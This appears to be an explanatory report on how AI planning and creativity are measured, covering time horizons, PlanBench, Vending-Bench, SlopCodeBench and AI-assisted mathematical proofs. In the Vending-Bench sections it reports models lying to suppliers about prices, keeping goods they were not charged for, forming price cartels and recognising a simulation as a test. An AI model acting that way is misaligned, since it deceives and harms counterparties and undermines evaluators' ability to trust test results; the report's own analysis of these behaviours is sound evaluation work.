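The long-run growth is still large after allowing for all of these objections. Kwa says it makes little difference to the overall trend whether the horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, was half a second or 3 seconds. Even from 3 seconds, reaching a 40-hour week is a 48,000-fold increase. If the early figure were 2.3 times too low and the latest one 2.3 times too high, the horizon would still have grown about 9,000-fold. Practice on similar tasks may explain part of this growth, but current models can do long, well-specified software tasks that earlier ones couldn't.

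The acceleration since 2024 is probably real too, though its size is less certain. It appears with two different sets of METR tasks and in the November update, but it rests on fewer models and on long tasks whose human times are often guesses. Small differences between models mean very little. For Opus 4.5, METR's interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than the estimate for either one, because an unusually hard task tends to lower both results. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

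Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time used. The long-run trend in the 2025 paper would bring the horizon to one month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, in September 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to one month in the spring of 2027. It isn't clear what a horizon that long would mean, since people usually work with others on projects that last months, and METR's earlier suite had no tasks that involved going back and forth with a person. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need the guidance a manager normally gives an employee or could do the whole job independently. The measurement can't answer that question until the tasks include this kind of interaction.

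## Testing planning when early choices have late consequences

A model can fail a long task because it chose a bad approach at the start, or because it made a mistake at step 40 of a good one. The first is a failure of planning, which means choosing a course of action in view of its later effects, and the second is a failure of execution. A cook who starts the rice and then finds that the stew needs three hours has planned badly, while burning the onions is a mistake in execution. A model's time horizon doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure. Testing planning therefore requires tasks in which early choices limit what is possible later, and a way to tell a bad choice from a mistake in carrying it out.

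### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t, so the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. Their scores on a one-step test differ by less than one percentage point, but on a 200-step task the first model succeeds 13% of the time and the second 82%. Someone who saw only the 200-step results might conclude that the second model had learned to plan, even if both had followed the same plan.

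Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that METR's time horizons could therefore grow exponentially while accuracy per step improves by less and less.

Agents can often repair their mistakes in real tasks, so they succeed more often than the formula predicts. A model that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors in time does about as well as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none. A model may therefore succeed on longer tasks because it checks its work better rather than because it plans better.

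### A test that supplies the plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by telling models exactly what to do at each step. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the testers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7.

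All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, the 32-billion-weight Qwen3, had a less than 50% chance of still having the correct total by turn 15. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the more the models made at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long history of answers, but not with one full of mistakes. Earlier errors didn't have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

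In the last experiment, the testers looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. According to the formula, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Claude on about 99.95%. GPT-5's list was five times as long as Claude's because GPT-5 was 0.04 percentage points more accurate per step, not because it planned better.

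Newer models have replaced all of these, and adding up numbers is far simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues consider success at adding necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. But testers can make the same comparison on other long tasks by running a model with and without a good plan supplied. If its success rate rises from 30% to 80% with the plan, poor planning probably caused most of its failures. If the rate rises only to 35%, the model has more trouble carrying out the steps than planning them.

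### Puzzles with exact rules

Testers can also ask for only a plan and have a program check whether it works, as in PlanBench, a collection of formal planning problems. Its best-known puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a model has to rearrange stacks of lettered blocks. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model may pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can't take a block that has another on top. Problems with 3 to 12 blocks need plans of 3 to 39 actions.

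Stacking even three blocks can require some foresight. Suppose C is on top of A, B is beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal but leaves A under both of them. The right first move is to move C to the table, which achieves neither half. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on basic problems and on problems with moves that, like this one, don't directly build the goal. o3 took an average of 76 seconds on the basic problems and 290 seconds on the others, of which it solved 70%.

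Newer models do better, though not all of them. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four sets of PlanBench problems. One is "mystery" Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words so that a model can't rely on having read about blocks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% by itself. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, but with the paper's method it solved every problem in three of the four sets. The method has the model restate each problem in PDDL, the formal language that conventional planning programs read.

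A high score on these tests may not show that a model plans well. If a conventional program does the search, the model can score 100% just by translating the problem well. A model that works alone can solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table, then building the towers from the bottom up. Suppose ten blocks stand in a tower and only the top one has to move to the table. The shortest plan takes 2 actions, but this method takes 34. Both plans would pass a test that checks only whether a plan works, so the tester should also compare the plan's length with the shortest possible one. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) evaluates models this way.

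### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Making a puzzle bigger doesn't necessarily make it a better test of planning. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave models four kinds of puzzle and varied the number of disks, checkers, blocks or people crossing a river. It compared models that reason at length with similar ones that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well or better while producing less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The paper concluded that reasoning models eventually reach the same fundamental limits as direct models.

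The Tower of Hanoi, one of the four puzzles, shows why this doesn't follow. The player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes 2^n − 1 moves, and a simple rule determines each move. A model that knew the rule and made each move with 99.9% accuracy would solve 77% of 8-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, but under 2% of 12-disk puzzles, which take 4,095. Its score would fall sharply even though its ability to plan hadn't changed.

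*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a rebuttal written largely by Claude Opus, also points out that some answers were too long for the models to write out. At ten tokens per move, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 330,000 tokens. Some of the puzzles also had no solution, so giving up on them was correct. The rebuttal recommends accepting other forms of answer, so that a test can distinguish failing to find a method from failing to carry it out.

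A short program that prints the moves would be one such answer. It would remove the problem of length, but programming textbooks contain that program, so a model could write it from memory. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning in either form. The objections refute the claim of a fundamental limit, but they don't show that the 2025 models planned well. Gemini 3 Flash's 97% on PlanBench is better evidence that later models can plan, at least on short problems with exact rules.

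### Running a simulated business

A model solving a formal puzzle knows every rule before it starts, but a business has to make decisions without knowing next month's demand or whether a supplier will deliver. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine with $500 of starting money and a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each task is simple, but a run used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest 30,000, so it had to rely on notes for anything older.

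Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, well above the $844 made by the one person who tried the task, for five hours. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In its shortest run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept being charged, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the model's memory filled up.

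Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores the agent by its bank balance at the end. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, but less reliable partners. Suppliers may quote outrageous prices or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. An agent that found a second supplier in March will be less disrupted when the first one closes in July.

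The table combines scores from that leaderboard, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for Gemini and Fable, 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after a simulated year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
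| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Each average covers only five or six runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5 and $1,074 for Astra, so Astra's lead over Opus 5 is fairly convincing, but the order of the lower half of the table could easily change if the test were repeated. The average also doesn't show how consistent a model's earnings are, which a business owner would most want to know. A model that earns $10,000 every time has the same average as one that earns $20,000 half the time and nothing the rest.

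Even the best models earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, almost four times Gemini's score. That figure is a calculation, not a score from a person who took the test. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better," referring to a real AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office.

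A high balance doesn't require much planning. Andon Labs says the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. An agent that restocked whatever was low each morning and haggled over every order might do well without planning beyond the next delivery.

Dishonesty can also raise a model's score. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for sodas, when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows it made the number up. GPT-6 Astra never lied by this standard, so its score is easier to accept as evidence of business skill.

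新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and recalled from the published paper how it sets demand for each product. This didn't help it much. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the low score. The result is therefore weak evidence about how Fable 5.2 would plan if it treated the business as real.

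*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, notes that it is hard to tell from final results alone why an agent succeeds or fails. It lists other business simulations that trace profits and losses to particular actions or score each part of the work separately. In Vending-Bench 2, the last weeks of the year would be a good place to look for evidence of planning. The agent is told that only its bank balance counts, so goods still unsold on the last day are worthless. An agent that plans ahead should order less and less as the end approaches, while one that follows a routine will keep restocking as usual.

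### Software that has to grow

Ordinary coding tests also miss the late effects of early choices, because the work ends once the code passes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to keep extending their own code, across 36 problems divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent gets new requirements and the code it wrote before, but it doesn't see the earlier conversation or the requirements for later stages.

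In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for words and text patterns. It then adds two more programming languages in stage two, searches by code structure in stage three, automatic repairs in stage four, and three more languages in stage five. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the program has to redo much of it at stages two and five, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate only has to add new parts.

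The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed any problem from start to finish. A full pass requires the code to pass the tests from all earlier stages too, so an unrepaired mistake at stage two makes every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when only each stage's new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the new tests for core functions counted. The full-pass score therefore has the compounding problem described above, and much of the gap between 14.8% and 28.1% may come from old errors rather than bad design. The study doesn't cover models released after GPT-5.5, including the GPT-6 models.

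Orlanski and colleagues also measure the design itself. They define a function's mass as its cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate paths through the code, times the square root of its number of lines. Structural erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of complexity 20 with 100 lines, and ten functions of complexity 4 with 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200 and the small ones have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 50%.

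Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 and repeated almost the same code for each of seven settings. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents' code and 0.34 for 473 open-source projects written mainly by people. This comparison is rough because the projects' maintainers may spend time tidying up the code, while the agents were told only to solve the problem.

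When the researchers told agents to write a plan before any code, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.29, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 8.2%. Across the three models tested this way, starting with cleaner code did little to slow the later decline, so agents can evidently write a plan without foreseeing what the code will need.

The share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Bad early design may have caused the drop, or the later stages may be harder. A tester could check by giving the same model a well-designed version of the program at stage four and asking it to continue. If it then passed stage five much more often than with its own code, its earlier choices would have caused the later failures.

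An agent can also do well here without foresight. If it is fast enough, it can rewrite all its code at each stage. It may also remember how a program developed, because some of the problems are inspired by popular open-source projects. Recording how much code an agent replaces, and what that costs, would help identify agents that rely on rewriting.

### Strategy games and text adventures

Games make it easier to see the later effects of a bad early choice, because a tester can replay them from any point. In a strategy game such as *Civilization*, a player who founds cities early has a weaker army for a while but a much richer country later. In a text adventure, where the player types commands and reads what happens, someone who leaves a lamp in the first house may be unable to cross a dark cave several hundred moves later.

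Both kinds of game have shortcuts. Fans have published complete solutions to the classic text adventures, and a model that has read one can follow it without planning. If the game awards points for each new room, an agent can collect many by wandering. In a strategy game, a standard opening and quick reactions may be enough to beat a weak computer opponent, so beating one is weak evidence of planning. The private ARC-AGI-3 games have no published solutions, and their scoring penalises wandering, but a model may also score low on them because it never worked out the rules.

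Testing strong models against each other avoids the problem of weak opponents. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can undercut each other, trade or cooperate. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games in September 2026. Sol won three and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7, but four games are too few for a firm ranking. Agents can also avoid competing by fixing prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

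### Comparing a model with a short-sighted player

To find out how much a task rewards planning, a tester can run a simple program that always takes the step with the largest immediate gain. If this program does nearly as well as the best models, the task doesn't test planning, even if it is long.

Suppose a game lasts ten weeks and the player starts with one vending machine. Each week, the player either earns $10 per machine or earns nothing and gets one more machine. The short-sighted player earns $10 every week and finishes with $100. Buying for the first k weeks and selling for the rest brings in

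10 × (1 + k) × (10 − k)

dollars, which is highest at $300, when k is 4 or 5. A model that finishes with $200 has captured half of what planning can add:

(200 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.5

The tester should also vary the length of the game. A model that has only learned to buy four machines first would look like a perfect planner in the ten-week version. In a four-week version it would earn nothing, while the short-sighted player would earn $40 and the best plan would earn $60.

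The delay between a choice and its effect on the score also matters. If the tester awards points along the way, as many games do, a system can pursue the next points without looking further ahead. Scoring only the final result removes this shortcut, but a single score gives little information, so the tester needs more runs. The result can also depend on when the tester measures it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems start real businesses with real money. By early December 2026, one business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. At that stage, a failing business can look the same as one that is investing in later growth.

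A test should include some moves that the player can't undo, because a system that can always go back can replace planning with trial and error. In Sokoban, the puzzle game behind *SokoBench* (2026), the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. A box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and the level is lost even though the player can keep moving. A tester could run the same levels with and without an undo button. If a model solves 90% of them with the button and 40% without it, it found most of its solutions in the first run by trial and error.

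Interruptions test whether a model can change a good plan when circumstances change. In the ten-week game, suppose a good player has bought a machine in each of the first three weeks and then learns that the game will end after week six. With four machines and three weeks left, selling in all three brings in $120. A player who sticks to the old plan and buys one more machine before selling makes only $100. To measure the effect of the interruption, the tester can save the game after week three and run it several times from there, announcing the early end in half of the runs. All the runs start from the same position, so earlier mistakes can't explain a difference between them.

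## Judging whether an AI system's ideas and discoveries are new

In a planning test, the designers set the rules and the goal, so they can often work out the best possible result in advance. Nobody can do that for creativity, because a new idea can't be in an answer key. Testers have to judge ideas after a system has produced them, checking that each is both new, unlike a recipe for bread, and valuable, unlike a random string of letters.

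### Combining ideas, exploring a style and changing the rules

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), describes three ways to arrive at a new idea. A person can combine familiar ideas that nobody had put together, such as a suitcase and wheels. A person can explore an accepted style and find something that others have missed, as a composer does when writing a new fugue. Or a person can change the rules to allow ideas that would have made no sense before. For two thousand years, geometers accepted Euclid's rule that only one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. In the nineteenth century, some geometers dropped this rule and found new kinds of geometry.

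Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to the world. A child may notice without help that adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, gives squares (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). Mathematicians have known this since antiquity, so the discovery adds nothing to mathematics, but it is good evidence of the child's ability. A company looking for a new drug needs ideas that are new to the world, whereas someone measuring what an AI system can do only needs to know that the idea was new to the system.

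Hardly anyone can check whether a language model's idea was already in its training data, because that data is vast and mostly secret. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on a proof about quantum computing with GPT-5. Within half an hour, it suggested a function that contained exactly the information the proof needed. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), Aaronson grants that GPT-5 may have seen this or something similar in training, but says he would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it. However, the same suggestion would be stronger evidence of ability from a student, who has read far less.

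A literature search can prove that an idea is old by finding a single earlier paper, but it can't prove that the idea is new, since the idea may appear under another name, in another language or in someone's lecture notes.

Demis Hassabis's "Einstein Test" would deal with this by controlling what the model has read. Developers would train a model only on texts from before 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be impressive, provided that no later text had got into the training data through a modern edition or a wrongly dated scan. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern developers use, and the model might fail for lack of training data rather than imagination.

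### Unusual uses for a brick

Psychologists have long measured what they call divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. One test, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words and compares all 21 pairs, using data on which words appear in similar contexts. If s is the similarity of a pair, the score is

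100 × average of (1 − s) over the 21 pairs

Choosing both "cat" and "dog" lowers the score because people write about them in similar ways, while choosing "cat" and "treaty" raises it. But a short program that looked up these similarities could choose seven words that score higher than nearly everyone's, without coming up with any ideas.

Another test is to list unusual uses for a common object. In 2023, Koivisto and Grassini compared 256 people with three chatbots on uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human answers were as good as the chatbots' or better. Those chatbots are now far out of date, and current models would probably score even higher.

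Higher scores on tests that ask for uses for a brick would be weak evidence that a model has new ideas, because the tests are decades old and the web is full of lists of answers. Testers often score an answer as original if few other people gave it. If only one person in 200 suggests grinding the brick into red pigment, a model trained on thousands of these lists can repeat that answer from its training data. The answer will count as original even though it isn't new to the model or to the world.

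Psychologists use these tests because people's scores correlate modestly with their creative achievements. A tester would have to show separately that a similar link exists for models, for example by checking whether the models with the highest scores also produce the best stories or research.

### Asking the same question many times

A single answer can't show the range of a system's ideas. If a model tells a million people the same bedtime story, it has produced at most one new story. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) therefore ask a model the same question repeatedly and count how many answers really differ.

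*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that people labelled 1,100 pairs of answers to decide what counts as different. The main score, distinct_k, is the number of different answers among k answers, counting those that amount to the same thing as one. If ten requests for a café name produce "The Daily Grind" six times, "Bean There" three times and "Harbour Coffee" once, distinct_10 is 3.

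The other score combines variety with quality. It assumes a user who reads one answer and then, with probability p, asks for another. The first answer therefore has a weight of 1, the second p, the third p² and so on, and an answer that repeats an earlier one earns nothing. Suppose p is 0.8 and a model gives three answers, each worth 10 points. If all three differ, the score is 10. If the second repeats the first, the score is

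(10 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 10) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) ≈ 6.7

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that their answers varied much less than those of human writers. Within a model family, larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones, so scores on ordinary benchmarks can rise while the range of ideas narrows.

Ten answers from one model all come from the same weights, whereas ten writers have led different lives. A single writer who answered the same question on ten mornings, with no memory of the earlier answers, might also repeat a favourite. Comparing a model with a group of writers is therefore the right way to test whether millions of users will receive the same ideas, but it is less suitable for judging whether the model is as inventive as one person. The model's answers became more varied when it could see its earlier ones and had to give a different one, so part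 of the problem is that a model normally has no access to the answers it has given other users.

A system can also give varied answers without being creative. Some NoveltyBench questions ask for something random, such as the roll of a 20-sided die. Ten rolls of a fair die give about eight different numbers on average, so a random-number generator would score very well on that question.

Different models may also give similar answers. In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. If other prompts produced the same pattern, switching to another company's model would give a user few new ideas.

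Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the responses, labelling each one by what it compared time to, and several methods contradicted the claim that the responses form two clusters. They also object that the original paper compared the similarity of answers to one question with a baseline of answers to unrelated questions. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, however original their writers are. Some of the effect remains despite this criticism, and the researchers leave open whether the hivemind is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably increases variety, contrary to the original paper's conclusion that only new training methods could solve the problem.

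A better baseline would be many people's answers to the same question. Until someone makes that comparison across a wide range of questions, the evidence that a single model repeats itself is stronger than the evidence that all models produce similar ideas.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Experts can judge novelty and value together. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran a blind comparison of research ideas about language models. They had 49 researchers write one idea each and an AI system write ideas on the same topics. They then used AI to put all the ideas into a similar style, so that reviewers couldn't recognise the source by its wording. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 79 reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average novelty score of 5.64, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas.

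The system had many more tries than the people. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how it looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates. NoveltyBench measures this lack of variety. Unlike the blind comparison, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore examines whether a whole collection of AI ideas is spread across a field in the same way as the ideas in human papers.

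The 2024 study's larger weakness was that nobody had tried the ideas. The same group's follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or the AI. They ran the experiments and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows how average scores changed between the review of the idea and the review of the finished work.

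| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the AI's ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas scored 4.83. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The AI's ideas fell clearly on all four scores, but the final gap of 0.65 points in effectiveness isn't statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI's lead disappeared, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

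First-round reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, while second-round reviewers could see the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that the researchers also ruled out changes made along the way as the explanation. The tournament may have contributed, because it picked the ideas that looked best on paper out of thousands. If it favoured the same surface qualities that reviewers like, the winners would disappoint more than ideas not selected this way.

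The AI system in these studies used a model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The design is still the best available for judging ideas that can't be checked automatically. A study that stops at the reviewers' first impression, or replaces the reviewers with another language model, leaves out the stage at which the AI's lead disappeared. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites evidence that AI reviewers also pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do.

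### Four checks on a solved open problem

An AI's solution to an open problem in mathematics can be judged without a panel to rate it. Experts wanted the answer before the AI produced it, so it has some value, and as far as they knew, nobody had found it. A reader can then ask whether the solution is correct, whether someone had already published it, what people contributed to it, and how many problems the company tried the AI on.

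**Is it correct?** For a proof, the best evidence is a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the program proves the right statement. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A careless version that covers only even numbers already known to be such sums is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Results without a Lean version deserve more caution. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results, 722 manuscripts by the count in Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). A day later it had withdrawn three and repaired 14 because of sign errors. A catalogue of the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), quotes the company's warning that some results without a Lean version could have issues.

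**Had someone already published it?** The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Even if all the answers were correct, they weren't evidence of creativity, because GPT-5 hadn't combined, explored or changed anything. It had shown that it was good at finding forgotten papers, which is a useful but different skill.

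Seven months later, in May 2026, the same check gave a different result for an OpenAI model's work on a problem Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart and conjectured a limit, and the model found an arrangement that breaks it. Quanta Magazine describes the solution as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, though mathematicians improved on it within weeks. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools were not new but their use in this area appears to be. The result was new to the world and is a clear case of combining ideas.

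**What did people contribute?** Their contributions can range from choosing the problem to supplying the central idea, and readers need a record to tell what they were. The record is unusually good for an August 2026 result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers. Claude (2026) lists the AI model as its author and credits Claude with the argument and its verification. According to the paper, Jarred Sumner, of Anthropic, posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two of the company's mathematicians took responsibility for communicating the result.

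Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) adds the transcript of the sub-agent that made the discovery, a copy of Claude working on one part of the problem. Another copy of Claude had written its instructions. The sub-agent worked for three and a half hours and made 53 tool calls, none of them to the internet, so it didn't look up the answer during the session. It found that the suggested approach didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way the instructions hadn't mentioned. The transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning and can't rule out that the model reproduced something from its training data. Even so, it is far better evidence of who did what than a company's summary.

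**How many problems did the company try?** If a company tries 1,000 open problems and publishes only the ten its system solves, readers might expect the system to solve the next problem too, when the chance is about 1%. The solved problems may also be ones that happen to suit AI. The company can address both concerns by publishing its failures or naming its targets in advance. The ten proofs are valid however many problems the company tried, whereas luck makes the published score too high when a company reports only the best of 27 benchmark scores.

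### The Unique Games proof

The collection OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that no fast method can tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can, unless a whole class of hard problems turns out to be easy. This implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the problem exactly (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

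The proof has a Lean version, so it passes the first check. Nobody had published a proof before, but a weaker result had just come out. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had spent months writing up a proof of the related 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Huxiu reports that Minzer heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have proved the full conjecture, and that the three posted their paper three days later. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 23 September in its file name. The rumour suggests that OpenAI had the result before the MIT paper appeared, so the paper is unlikely to have been its source. Both proofs use new error-correcting codes, and a specialist's comparison would help show how independent they are.

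Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked towards the conjecture for many years, read the proof the night it was released. In messages that Aaronson quotes, she says it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In proofs like this one, a code is a redundant way of writing down a proposed solution, so that a few random checks reveal whether it is sound. Earlier work relied on the "long code" or a shortened version of it. Moshkovitz says the new proof uses neither, and describes its construction as recursive, meaning it is built from smaller versions of itself.

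The proof goes further than the unit-distance result because it introduces a new code rather than using a known tool in a new place. It is less clear whether the proof changes the rules. Researchers in the field already followed its overall plan of combining a code with a noise test, so the proof looks like a very deep exploration of an existing style. The case for a change of rules will be stronger if the new code makes possible other proofs that the old codes ruled out. Moshkovitz noted that the paper relies on earlier work without explaining how it gets around known impossibility results, so the field may have something to learn here.

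These are one expert's first impressions. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to extract its main claims, and she still thinks a more natural proof may exist. Aaronson wrote that humans had so far understood almost none of the proofs in the collection. Judging whether an idea is new requires understanding it, which takes much longer than checking that it is correct.

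### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the expected number. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean.

The two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof the next day. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that the code states the hypothesis correctly, the proof doesn't change its definition or use a loophole in the software, and several independent checking programs accept it. For the proof to be wrong, all of these programs would need to have a bug.

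Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing one without AI for some time and had shown other mathematicians a draft of about 900 pages. The draft was unfinished when Alpöge made his announcement, and mathematicians are still working through it. Masullo's proof takes a distinct approach, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

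The human contribution was large. In the announcement, which Borretti's *Re: Riemann* (2026) quotes, Alpöge says he led the work towards combining two quite different ideas that had appeared together in a simpler setting, and found the right full-scale situation to match it. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

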